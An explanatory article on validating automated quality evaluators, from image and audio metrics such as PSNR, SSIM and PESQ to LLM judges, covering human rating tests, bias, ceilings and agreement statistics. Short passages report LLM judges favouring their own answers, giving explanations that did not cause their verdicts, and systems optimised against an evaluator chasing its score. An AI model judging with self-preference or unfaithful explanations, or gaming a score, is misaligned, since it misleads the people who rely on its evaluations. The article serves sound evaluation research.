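# What validating image and audio quality metrics teaches about trusting automated evaluators

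## Automated quality metrics and the human judgments they stand in for

An automated evaluator is a program that scores pictures, video, sound or text in place of a person. Most are metrics, which return a number, such as decibels for a compressed photograph or a score out of five for a phone call. Another kind, the LLM judge, has spread quickly since 2023. It is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. Researchers check both kinds by asking people to score some of the same material and comparing the results. The people's scores are called human reference ratings, and comparing them with the evaluator's output is the core of validating an evaluator.

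### Why people built metrics

Researchers use automated quality metrics mainly because human ratings take time and money to collect. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) called human rating the only "correct" way to measure the quality of pictures that people will look at, but usually too inconvenient, slow and expensive.

The public test collection TID2013 shows how much time human ratings take. It holds 3,000 damaged pictures made from 25 originals. *Image database TID2013* (Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues, 2015) reports that volunteers completed 971 usable sessions of about 17 minutes each. In each session, one person made 540 choices between two damaged versions of the same picture. That comes to 524,340 choices and roughly 275 hours. A team tuning a compression program may want to score dozens of settings in an afternoon, and each new setting produces new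 pictures that nobody has rated. The simplest metric can score them with one multiplication and two additions per pixel, according to *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009).

Wang and colleagues listed three uses for a metric: monitoring quality while a service runs, tuning a system's settings, and comparing finished systems. Human panels are poorly suited to the first. Corriveau, Webster and colleagues made that point about live video in *Video Quality Experts Group* (2000), a report on the first large test by the group of the same name (VQEG). Specialists had formed VQEG in 1997 to check video metrics against viewers' judgments, and the paper concluded that no metric could yet replace the viewers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, was still cautious in its recommendation on high-definition television. ITU (2012)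 wrote only that automatic measurement "may complement" human tests.

### The main families

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares a damaged picture with its original, pixel by pixel, and converts the average squared error into a score in decibels, where higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares the two pictures patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives a perfect copy a score of 1. Its designers assumed that human vision is specialised for picking out structure, so losing a pattern should lower the score more than a change in overall brightness.

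Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) predicts how listeners would rate a transmitted speech recording by comparing it with the clean original. The ITU published it in 2001 for telephone networks and withdrew it in 2018 in favour of a successor, POLQA, but engineers mostly kept using PESQ. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found over 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ in 2024 and just over 100 for POLQA.

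Evaluating generated pictures requires a different kind of metric, because a newly invented face has no original to compare it with. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the statistical distance between a large set of generated pictures and a large set of real ones, so it cannot score a single picture. CLIPScore rates how well one picture matches a text, using a neural network trained on pictures and their captions.

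A learned MOS predictor is a neural network that is trained on items people have already rated and then predicts the mean opinion score (MOS), a panel's average rating, for a new item. Torcoli and colleagues mention several related networks that predict a recording's PESQ score without the clean original. These networks predict listeners' ratings only indirectly, because PESQ is itself an estimate of those ratings.

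LLM judges were the last of these evaluators to appear. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms, in which the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades an answer with a reference solution. In the paper's tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

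### Two pictures with the same PSNR

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE). For an original with pixel values $x_i$ and a copy with values $y_i$, over $N$ pixels:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 for an ordinary 8-bit grey picture.

A strip of four pixels brightens steadily, with values 100, 120, 140 and 160. One copy adds 10 to every pixel, giving 110, 130, 150 and 170. Each squared error is 100, so the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/100)$, about 28.1 dB. A second copy adds 10 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 10 from the other two, giving 110, 110, 150 and 150. Its squared errors are also 100 each, so it has the same PSNR. But the first copy is still a smooth ramp, only slightly brighter, while the second has become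 two flat steps.

Wang and Bovik added a constant to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and in another copy they randomly added or subtracted the same constant at each pixel. Both copies have an MSE of 400, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 22.1 dB. The first looks like a brighter print of the photograph, while the second is covered in grain. SSIM distinguishes them, with scores of 0.982 for the first and 0.403 for the second.

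Human ratings support the example. In TID2013 and its predecessor, TID2008, most kinds of damage were adjusted to the same fixed PSNR levels, so that any difference in the ratings had to come from the kind of damage. In *Color Image Database TID2013*, Ponomarenko, Ieremeiev and colleagues report that at equal PSNR, people rating the TID2008 images found spatially correlated noise (blotchy grain, in which neighbouring pixels have similar errors) among the most annoying of the common faults. A shift in overall brightness hardly affected their ratings, provided it was not too large.

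PSNR can also rank two pictures in the wrong order. Wang and Bovik shifted a portrait of Einstein slightly to the right, which viewers barely notice, and the MSE rose to 871. Visibly blurring the same portrait gave an MSE of 308, so the blurred portrait's PSNR is more than 4 dB higher. SSIM also ranks this pair incorrectly, with 0.404 for the shifted portrait and 0.641 for the blurred one.

On TID2013, SSIM did not match human judgments better than PSNR. Ponomarenko and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each metric and the human ratings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all 24 kinds of damage, PSNR reached 0.640 and SSIM 0.637, while the best metrics reached about 0.85. SSIM had a good argument and some striking demonstrations behind it, but nobody could have predicted this result from either, which is why engineers test a metric's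 agreement with people instead of assuming it.

### The vocabulary of measurement

The **mean opinion score** (MOS) is the average rating that a panel gives one item. The usual scale, described in *A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (2019), runs from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). If five listeners give a recording 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, its MOS is 4.0. In TID2013, the MOS instead runs from 0 to 9 and counts how many of its nine comparisons a picture won, so a 4.0 there means something different.

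A full-reference metric compares an item with its undamaged original, as PSNR, SSIM and PESQ do. A no-reference metric uses only the item itself, as a phone app does when it flags a blurry photograph. Measuring quality without the original is harder. VQEG's second television test began with both types of model. According to VQEG's *FRTV Phase II*, every no-reference model dropped out before the end, while the ITU judged four full-reference models accurate enough to standardise.

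LLM judges show a similar gap. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. The parallel with image metrics is loose, because a mathematics problem may have many good solutions while a photograph has only one original.

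Item-level agreement measures how often a judge chooses the same answer as the expert on individual questions. System-level agreement measures whether the judge's verdicts, added up, rank the chatbots in the same order as the expert's. Two judges with the same item-level agreement can produce different rankings. Suppose an expert compares chatbots A and B on 100 questions and prefers A on 70. A judge that contradicts the expert on 20 questions has 80% item-level agreement. If the errors fall in proportion, 14 on questions that A won and 6 on questions that B won, A still leads by 62 to 38. If all 20 fall on questions that A won, the chatbots tie at 50 each.

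Reliability is how consistently an evaluator gives the same answer when it repeats a measurement. Validity is how well the score reflects the property people want to measure. PSNR is perfectly reliable because the same two files always give the same number, but its validity is limited, as the photographs above show.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take both terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. The version of PESQ for wideband speech had a systematic error. In 2018, more than a decade after publishing that version, the ITU acknowledged that some of its filter settings were wrong and that it scored speech about 0.8 points too low on average. Finding such an error requires listeners' ratings, because running the program again would not expose it.

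People who use LLM judges make the same mistake, because repeating a prompt is easier than recruiting raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Its correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.275, and it scored the answers 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The title uses "reliability" for what measurement theory calls validity. The raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, so noise in their scores cannot explain the judge's disagreement with them. Both judges were weak by current standards, and the answers came from a tiny, outdated model, so the exact figures should not be assumed to hold for stronger judges.

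The same gap appeared in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used three much stronger judges on human-rights cases. The judges agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did, yet the best of them, GPT-5.5, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human consensus. On the simpler question of whether something occurred in a text at all, the same judges matched the human labels 96–98% of the time. Validity applies to a particular score used for a particular purpose, so the same judge can be valid for one task but not another.

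Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Two of the 21 judges they tested showed a milder form of this problem. Both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, but the worse one, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time.

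*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) splits validity into two requirements. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and it should change when a small edit alters that property. The judges in that study scored 0.945 on the first requirement and 0.319 on the second. PSNR fails both. It drops sharply when a picture shifts slightly sideways, and it can give a noisy picture the same score as one with a harmless change in brightness.

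An evaluator's **domain of validity** is the range of material and systems on which it has been checked against human judgments. Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari (2008), in *Scope of validity of PSNR in image/video quality assessment*, showed that PSNR is a valid measure of video quality as long as the video and the type of compression program stay the same, but that its correlation with viewers' judgments falls steeply when the video changes. Korhonen and You, in *Peak signal-to-noise ratio revisited*, attribute much of this drop to a systematic shift in PSNR from one piece of content to another. Noise that is hard to see in foliage is obvious on a face, so the same PSNR can look fine in one scene and bad in another. They also found that PSNR sometimes matches or beats far more elaborate metrics when the content is fixed.

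How well a metric agrees with people also depends on the kind of damage. On TID2013, PSNR's rank correlation with people was 0.91 for three standard faults (simple noise, blur and JPEG compression) but 0.64 for all 24. An engineer who had tested only those three would have had good evidence for trusting PSNR, but would have been wrong to trust it on much of the rest.

### What LLM judges share with the older metrics

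An LLM judge, like PSNR or PESQ, is a cheap substitute for human ratings that researchers check against a sample of those ratings and then apply to many more items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) carefully compared three judges with labels from five experts, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The judges' kappas were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range found between pairs of experts, and the study took this as support for letting the judges score the whole benchmark. This required little extrapolation because the checked items came from the same benchmark.

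LLM judges are often used on tasks very different from those on which they were validated. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how early studies compared the judges with existing human ratings of summaries and dialogues, and how that evidence became the basis for using them on many other tasks. Researchers now also use them to label data, supply feedback in training and assess safety. Even a small change in the material can matter. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether a judge could replace a human reviewer. GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models. The result is tentative because there were five reviewers, but model-written solutions are what most people want an LLM judge to assess.

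PSNR has no settings to choose, but an LLM judge follows a written instruction, which may not match the one the human raters had. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed studies that validated LLM judges on SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original raters had a definition of fluency, a five-point scale and five summaries to compare at once. One study gave the judge no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the scales ranged from two options to 100 points. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, ties validity to a precise definition of the concept being measured, and in these studies the definition changed between the human and automated evaluations.

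An LLM judge can also explain its verdict, whereas a decibel figure comes with no explanation. Zheng and colleagues count this as a major advantage, and it does help readers catch some blunders. But the explanation may not be the cause of the verdict. In one of their examples, GPT-4 preferred the first of two answers, saying it was more detailed. When they swapped the order, it preferred the other answer, so greater detail cannot have decided both verdicts.

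Finally, the judge may be the same model as the system it scores, or a closely related one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and that an early version of Anthropic's Claude gave its own a 25% higher win rate. They did not think this proved self-preference, because both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited. Still, this sort of error always goes in the same direction, as with the 20 verdicts against chatbot A, so collecting more verdicts will not average it out.

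### The order of the work

Validation begins with the human ratings, since every later figure depends on them. Engineers then choose a statistic that measures agreement with those ratings without overstating it. They repeat the comparison on material that the evaluator's developers have never seen, and then on new kinds of system, where many later metrics have had the same trouble with unfamiliar damage that PSNR had. They also introduce faults deliberately to find out which ones leave the score unchanged. The hardest test is to train a system to raise the score, because the system then changes in whatever direction the evaluator rewards, whether or not people would notice an improvement. Finally, engineers report the scores together with their known errors. Automated tests of AI alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, need the same work, but for some of them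 it is much less clear what the human reference ratings should be.

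## Collecting the human ratings that an evaluator is checked against

The ratings people give an image or recording depend on what the experimenters ask, whom they recruit and what else the participants see or hear in the same session. The same metric can match one set of ratings closely and another poorly, so anyone checking a metric needs to know how the ratings were collected.

### Setting up a rating test

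Experimenters first decide what to ask the raters. Telephone tests often follow the ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800. According to the listening-test laboratory FORCE Technology, a P.800 test may ask how good the speech sounds or how much effort it takes to understand. A call on a hissing line can be unpleasant but easy to follow, so the two questions may produce different scores. To prevent mix-ups, ITU (2016) set out terms that show whether a mean opinion score (MOS) refers to listening, talking or conversation, and whether it came from people or a program. Other panels have different tasks, such as telling generated photographs from real ones. Some properties, such as whether an AI model is hiding its aims, can't be rated by inspecting an output.

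Ratings also depend on the viewing conditions. The ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, specifies a dim room and a fixed distance from the screen, optimally 3.2 times the picture height for high-definition television. Experimenters test each viewer's eyesight and colour vision, and if they use a consumer television, they have to switch off its automatic picture enhancement. A session lasts at most half an hour and opens with about five practice items, whose scores the experimenters discard because viewers are still getting used to the scale.

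BT.500 recommends at least 15 viewers and classifies smaller studies as informal. The uncertainty in a mean score is roughly $\pm 1.96\,S/\sqrt{N}$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the individual ratings and $N$ is the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters. For example, if $S$ is 0.8 on a five-point scale, 15 raters give a margin of about ±0.4 and 60 give about ±0.2.

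Experimenters also have to find material that is hard enough to reveal differences between compression programs, most of which handle a static shot of a newsreader well. When content affects the results, the ITU advises using at least four scenes, half of them definitely difficult and half moderately difficult, that could all plausibly appear on television.

*Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) reports a small listening test that compared programs for removing noise from speech. Twelve audio experts listened in a soundproof booth, with the same model of headphones and the same volume, and each chose the better-sounding recording in 56 pairs. The comparison used 48 of those pairs. Another three came at the start as training, and five were scattered through the session to check that the listener was still paying attention.

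### Three standard designs

P.800's basic method is single-item rating, in which a listener hears one short clip and scores it on the usual five-point scale without comparing it with anything else, as the software company Fora Soft explains. This is quick and suits phone calls, where the listener never hears the undamaged original. It suits broadcast sound less well. The European Broadcasting Union tried the P.800 family of methods on typical broadcast material and found that none combined an absolute scale, a comparison with a reference, and small margins of error from a panel of reasonable size.

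In double-stimulus rating, one of the methods in BT.500, viewers also see the original. Fora Soft describes the version that broadcasters use for high-quality video. The viewer sees the original and the processed copy, often twice each, without knowing which is which, and marks both on a continuous line. The result is the difference between the two marks. If a viewer gives the original 82 and the copy 74, the copy loses 8 points, and a stricter viewer who marks them 62 and 54 gets the same result. The method works best when the copy is nearly as good as the original, because a five-point scale is too coarse to show such small losses, but it needs two ratings for every result. VQEG used it to collect over 26,000 scores at eight laboratories for its first television test.

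The third design, MUSHRA, is for sound with obvious flaws, such as music streamed at a low data rate. The name stands for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", and the rules are in the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), also called BS.1534. The listener gets the labelled original and a row of unlabelled versions, and rates each unlabelled version on a slider from 0 to 100. Most of these come from the systems under test. One is the original again (the hidden reference), and two are muffled copies (the anchors), one with everything above 3.5 kHz removed and the other with everything above 7 kHz removed. The listener can switch freely between all the versions, including the labelled original. This helps because two systems may both sound very different from the original but only slightly different from each other,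 and a listener who compared each one only with the original could miss that difference.

MUSHRA listeners must be trained beforehand on the full range of faults in the test. ITU says 20 experienced listeners are often enough when the test is tightly controlled. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most are above 80, the listeners may be inexperienced, the material too easy, or the systems too good for this kind of test. ITU has a separate method for very small faults, BS.1116, in which listeners must first detect the fault.

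### Deciding which raters to keep

Experimenters also use the hidden reference and the anchors to identify careless listeners. The ITU tells them to exclude anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, since that person is reporting damage in an undamaged recording. They should also exclude anyone who scores the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the items. Items on which over a quarter of the panel scores the anchor that high don't count toward this second limit, because the filter may have removed nothing audible from those recordings.

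Under BT.500's rule for small panels of non-experts, experimenters count how often a viewer's score falls far above or far below the panel's average. They reject the viewer if this happens in more than 5% of cases and the two directions are roughly balanced. Suppose two people each rate 100 pictures and stray far from the average on 11 of them. The experimenters would reject as erratic the person who was too high six times and too low five times, but keep the person who was too low all 11 times, whom they would consider merely strict.

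A strict rater's scores are easy to correct. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) measures how much a listener's scores typically differ from the average that other listeners gave the same recordings, then subtracts that difference from each of the listener's scores. A listener who usually scores half a point below everyone else has half a point added to every rating.

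Screening can also remove sincere but unusual opinions. *TPIFM* (2026), a study of remote collaboration in augmented reality, correlated each participant's ratings with the panel's averages and looked more closely at anyone below 0.75. Twelve of the 96 correlations were below that threshold, but the researchers found nothing abnormal in those ratings and kept everybody. This seems the right default, since discarding everyone who disagrees would make the ratings look more consistent than public opinion is.

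### Why MOS values from different tests do not compare

Listeners tend to use the whole scale, even when everything they hear is good. This is called range-equalizing bias, and screening listeners won't remove it because the whole panel shares it.

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured how large this bias can be. They started with BVCC, a collection of speech from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers and voice converters from the previous decade or so. One large panel had rated the whole collection together. They then ran four new tests, using recordings from only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems in turn. Recordings from the top 11 had received no 1s in the original test, but they received many when listeners heard only those 11 systems. One system from 2011 fell by 1.28 points on the five-point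 scale.

The best systems scored about the same or slightly higher in the new tests, while the systems at the bottom of each new test fell. The new tests had different listeners, but a harsher panel would have lowered all the scores. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since high scores remained more common than low ones. Still, the system that dropped most in each of the four tests lost between 0.89 and 1.28 points.

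Other comparisons suggest the same thing. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a study that retested three systems from a 2013 speech-synthesis contest alongside four modern ones. The older systems' scores dropped by one point, but their order stayed the same. Cooper and Yamagishi also traced the published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser from Google, which had a MOS of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests differed in many other ways too, so range-equalizing bias is only a possible explanation for the decline, and the three scores alone can't show whether the speech had become worse.

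Suppose a company measures a MOS of 4.1 for its new voice and finds a rival's voice listed at 3.9 in a paper. Changing the other voices in a test can shift a score by much more than 0.2, so the comparison is almost meaningless. The company has to put both voices in the same test. For television, ITU likewise warns against reading most of these scores in absolute terms, because judgments vary with the range of quality shown. Anchors help but don't solve the problem. When researchers kept MUSHRA's anchors constant but changed the mix of good and bad recordings around them, scores still moved, and ITU says not to use the anchors to rescale results from one test to another.

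Narrowing the range makes it easier to separate close rivals. Among the top 11 systems, the original test found only two pairs that differed by more than chance, while the test with those 11 alone found 25. A wide test is still good for placing a system roughly, but a MOS predictor trained on one has learned from ratings that barely distinguish the best systems. Pooling scores from several tests, as if a 4 always meant the same thing, also makes the predictor learn the differences between the tests along with the differences in quality.

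### The human ceiling

Even in a well-run test, a second panel would give slightly different average ratings. A metric cannot predict differences that depend on who happened to be on the panel, so its correlation with the ratings has an upper limit below 1, called the human ceiling.

Let $T$ be the average score an item would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Let $E$ be the error that comes from asking only a few of them, and let $Y = T + E$ be the MOS on record. A perfect metric would return $T$. If the errors are unrelated to $T$, the correlation between the perfect metric and the recorded scores is

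$$\text{corr}(T,Y)=\frac{\text{Cov}(T,\,T+E)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(T)\,\text{Var}(Y)}}=\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(T)\,\text{Var}(Y)}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(Y)}}$$

The fraction under the last root is the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between items. It is also the expected correlation between two independent panels of the same size, because $T$ is all the two panels share. So the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. If two panels correlate at 0.81, a perfect metric should reach 0.90.

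Suppose the true scores of a set of speech clips have a variance of 0.64, and individual listeners' ratings of any one clip have a variance of 1. With four listeners per clip, the error variance is 1/4, the reliability is 0.64/0.89 = 0.72, and the ceiling on a metric's correlation with the ratings is 0.85. A metric that correlates at 0.80 is therefore close to the ceiling. With eight listeners per clip, the ceiling rises to 0.91, and the same metric, unchanged, would correlate at about 0.86.

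How much the clips vary in quality matters as much as the number of listeners. If all the clips are good and their true scores have a variance of only 0.09, four listeners per clip limit a metric's correlation with the ratings to 0.51. An excellent metric could therefore look poor on such a set.

Engineers can rarely afford to run a test twice, so *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from a single test. The method divides the variance of each item's individual ratings by its number of raters, takes the mean over all items, and subtracts that mean from the variance of the recorded averages. The difference estimates $\text{Var}(T)$. Some items can have more raters, or more disagreement, than others. Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with three ratings each.

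To check the method, Cumlin split the ratings in existing datasets into two halves and used one half to predict how well the two would correlate. For BVCC, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80. For SOMOS, another collection of synthetic speech, both were 0.28. Even a perfect metric could not correlate above 0.53 with half of the SOMOS ratings, which is about nine per clip. Dataset builders had been checking reliability by repeatedly drawing half of the raters at random. That method put the reliability of SOMOS at 0.72, far above the 0.30 that Cumlin measured between two separate groups of raters.

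The ceiling helps to tell whether a low correlation comes from a weak metric or from noisy ratings. Cumlin tested DNSMOS Pro, a learned MOS predictor, on 2,500 speech clips with five ratings each. The last column below is the metric's correlation divided by the ceiling, a rough estimate of what its correlation would be with error-free ratings.

| Clips | Metric's correlation | Human ceiling | Correlation ÷ ceiling |
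|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Some frequencies filtered out | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean speech | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

Listeners disagreed more on clips with bursts of distortion, which accounts for part of the drop. But the metric is also much further below its ceiling on those clips, so better ratings alone would not make up the drop.

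The ceiling covers only random error. A mistake that all raters share, such as range-equalizing bias, stays inside $T$.

### Human agreement about text

The same reasoning applies when people rate text, where the usual measure is how often two raters choose the same answer. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, each of which has a follow-up. When raters could call a tie, two of them agreed on 63% of the votes about the first answers and 67% of those about the follow-ups, where chance would give 33%. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 81% and 82%, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4's agreement with people also rose, from 66% to 85%. Its reported agreement of over 80% therefore holds only for votes in which neither GPT-4 nor the person called a tie.

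GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is higher than the 81% agreement between people, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it judges better than they do. Suppose that 90% of people prefer the first answer in every pair. Two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 90% of the time. A judge can exceed the agreement between people simply by lacking individual quirks, so matching that agreement is a fairly weak test.

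*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* shows how hard these comparisons can be to interpret. In the study, three senior law students and three LLM judges graded GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They scored each step of the argument from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, using the court's own reasoning as the reference. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the LLM judges and only 0.09 among the students. But the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average score, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5 and 0.16 and 0.24 for the other two. The researchers concluded that the judges were consistent with a pattern they shared, not with human judgment.

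The conclusion is plausible, but the human ratings are too noisy to establish it firmly. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their alpha was low because nearly all their scores were near the top of the scale and so varied little, as with the speech clips that were all good. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with it. By that standard the best judge's 0.33 is respectable, though 0.16 is still poor. On a second criterion, conciseness, the judges agreed with each other no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). Both groups ranked the three tested prompts in the same order, so a team that only wanted to choose a prompt would have made the same choice using either group's scores.

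The judges matched the students almost perfectly on whether a step was present at all, but a judge that always answered "yes" would have done just as well, because the students found about 98% of the steps present.

The judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* did much better, agreeing with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Each judge was checked on 135 items against the experts' majority label. That label is less noisy than any one expert's, which gave the judges a small advantage over the individual experts they were compared with, as in the 90% example. Still, the judges' kappas were high in absolute terms. The difference from the court study is probably due to the questions. Whether a formula contains a particular term has a definite answer, and some of these judges could run code to check, while rating how comprehensive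 a legal argument is from 1 to 5 leaves much more room for opinion.

### When more than one label is defensible

Two careful people can read the same comment and disagree about whether it is toxic, because the instructions don't settle the matter or because the answer depends on who is speaking to whom. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. This section has so far treated disagreement as noise around one true score, but adding raters does not remove this kind of disagreement.

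Zheng and colleagues found something similar on MT-Bench. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own vote in only 34%. So in at least 41% of these disagreements, the rater considered GPT-4's verdict reasonable but kept their own. A fluent explanation may have swayed some raters, but it is hard to believe that all of these cases had a single correct answer.

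When experimenters force each rater to pick one label, the worse of two automated judges can score higher. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. On the 40 unclear ones, raters give the writer the benefit of the doubt and choose "not toxic". Judge A labels all 60 clear comments correctly but chooses "toxic" for the unclear ones, so it agrees with the raters 60% of the time. Judge B chooses "not toxic" for the unclear ones, as the raters do, but gets 15 of the clear ones wrong. It agrees with the raters 85% of the time, so it scores higher despite making the only real mistakes.

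*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, separates the reasons why human labels vary. Raters may interpret an item differently, make a mistake, or see two acceptable answers and have to choose one. Forcing them to give a single label hides which of these happened. The remedy is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual forced-choice method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with the fuller labels. The two methods should mostly agree where the instructions leave little doubt.

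An average score of 3 can mean that everyone found a recording fair, or that half the panel loved it and half hated it. The ITU therefore tells experimenters running audio tests to plot the individual scores before averaging them, and to analyse the distribution separately if it has more than one peak.

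## Choosing the statistic that shows agreement with people

Engineers can compare a metric's scores with a panel's ratings of the same items in several ways, and a metric can do well on one measure and badly on another. VQEG's *Evaluation of new methods for objective testing of video quality* (1998), the plan for the group's first television test, lists three things to look for in a metric: accuracy, ranking items in the right order, and consistency, meaning few large errors.

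### Four common statistics

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line when an engineer plots the metric's scores against the human ratings. For scores $x_i$ and ratings $y_i$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$:

$$r=\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever the line's height or slope. A metric that scores every recording 0.8 points too low therefore still has a correlation of 1. Wideband PESQ scores were too low by about that much on average, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

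Spearman rank correlation applies the Pearson formula to the items' ranks instead of their scores. It measures only how closely the metric's ordering of the items matches people's, and ignores how far apart the scores are.

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of a miss in rating points. If $\hat y_i$ is the rating that the metric predicts for item $i$, then

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (\hat y_i-y_i)^2}$$

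The metric that is always 0.8 points too low has an RMSE of 0.8.

The outlier ratio is the share of items where the metric's error is larger than uncertainty in the panel's ratings can explain. VQEG set the limit at twice the standard error of the human rating. Suppose two metrics each score ten clips, and the limit is 0.4 points for every clip. The first metric is off by 0.3 on every clip. The second gets nine exactly right and is off by 0.95 on the tenth. Both have an RMSE of 0.30, but the first has no outliers and the second has an outlier ratio of 10%.

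The ITU's current guidance on these comparisons is *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation* (2020), also called P.1401. It includes a version of RMSE that counts only the part of each error that exceeds the panel's margin. By this measure, the steady metric's error is 0 and the other's is 0.17.

P.1401 also covers tests of whether one metric's lead over another could be due to chance. *Perceived Audiovisual Quality Modelling* (2018) describes the test for correlations, which first converts each correlation $r$ to $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. Suppose two metrics have correlations of 0.85 and 0.80 on 100 items. The converted values are 1.256 and 1.099, and the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2/97}$, or 0.144. The difference is 1.1 standard errors, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. A lead of that size would need about 310 items to reach the threshold.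 This test treats the two correlations as coming from separate sets of items, so it is rather cautious when both metrics score the same items.

### Fitting a curve before measuring errors

PSNR is in decibels and ratings usually run from 1 to 5, so engineers have to convert one scale to the other before they can calculate an error. A straight-line conversion often fits badly. Suppose six pictures with PSNRs of 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 dB have mean ratings of 1.2, 1.4, 2.3, 3.7, 4.6 and 4.8. PSNR ranks the pictures in the same order as the ratings, but the Pearson correlation is 0.977 because the points form an S. The best straight line predicts a rating of 0.93 for the worst picture and 5.07 for the best, both outside the 1-to-5 scale.

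VQEG's plan attributes this shape partly to the raters, who compress their scores near the ends of a scale. The ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004), or BT.1676, similarly reports that straight lines consistently fit video ratings poorly at the extremes. To correct for this, it fits a curve that converts metric scores to predicted ratings and then measures the errors around the curve. According to Pinson's *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, P.1401 uses a cubic polynomial. *A ParaBoost Stereoscopic Image Quality Assessment (PBSIQA) System* (2016), which introduced a metric for 3D pictures, used an S-shaped logistic curve.

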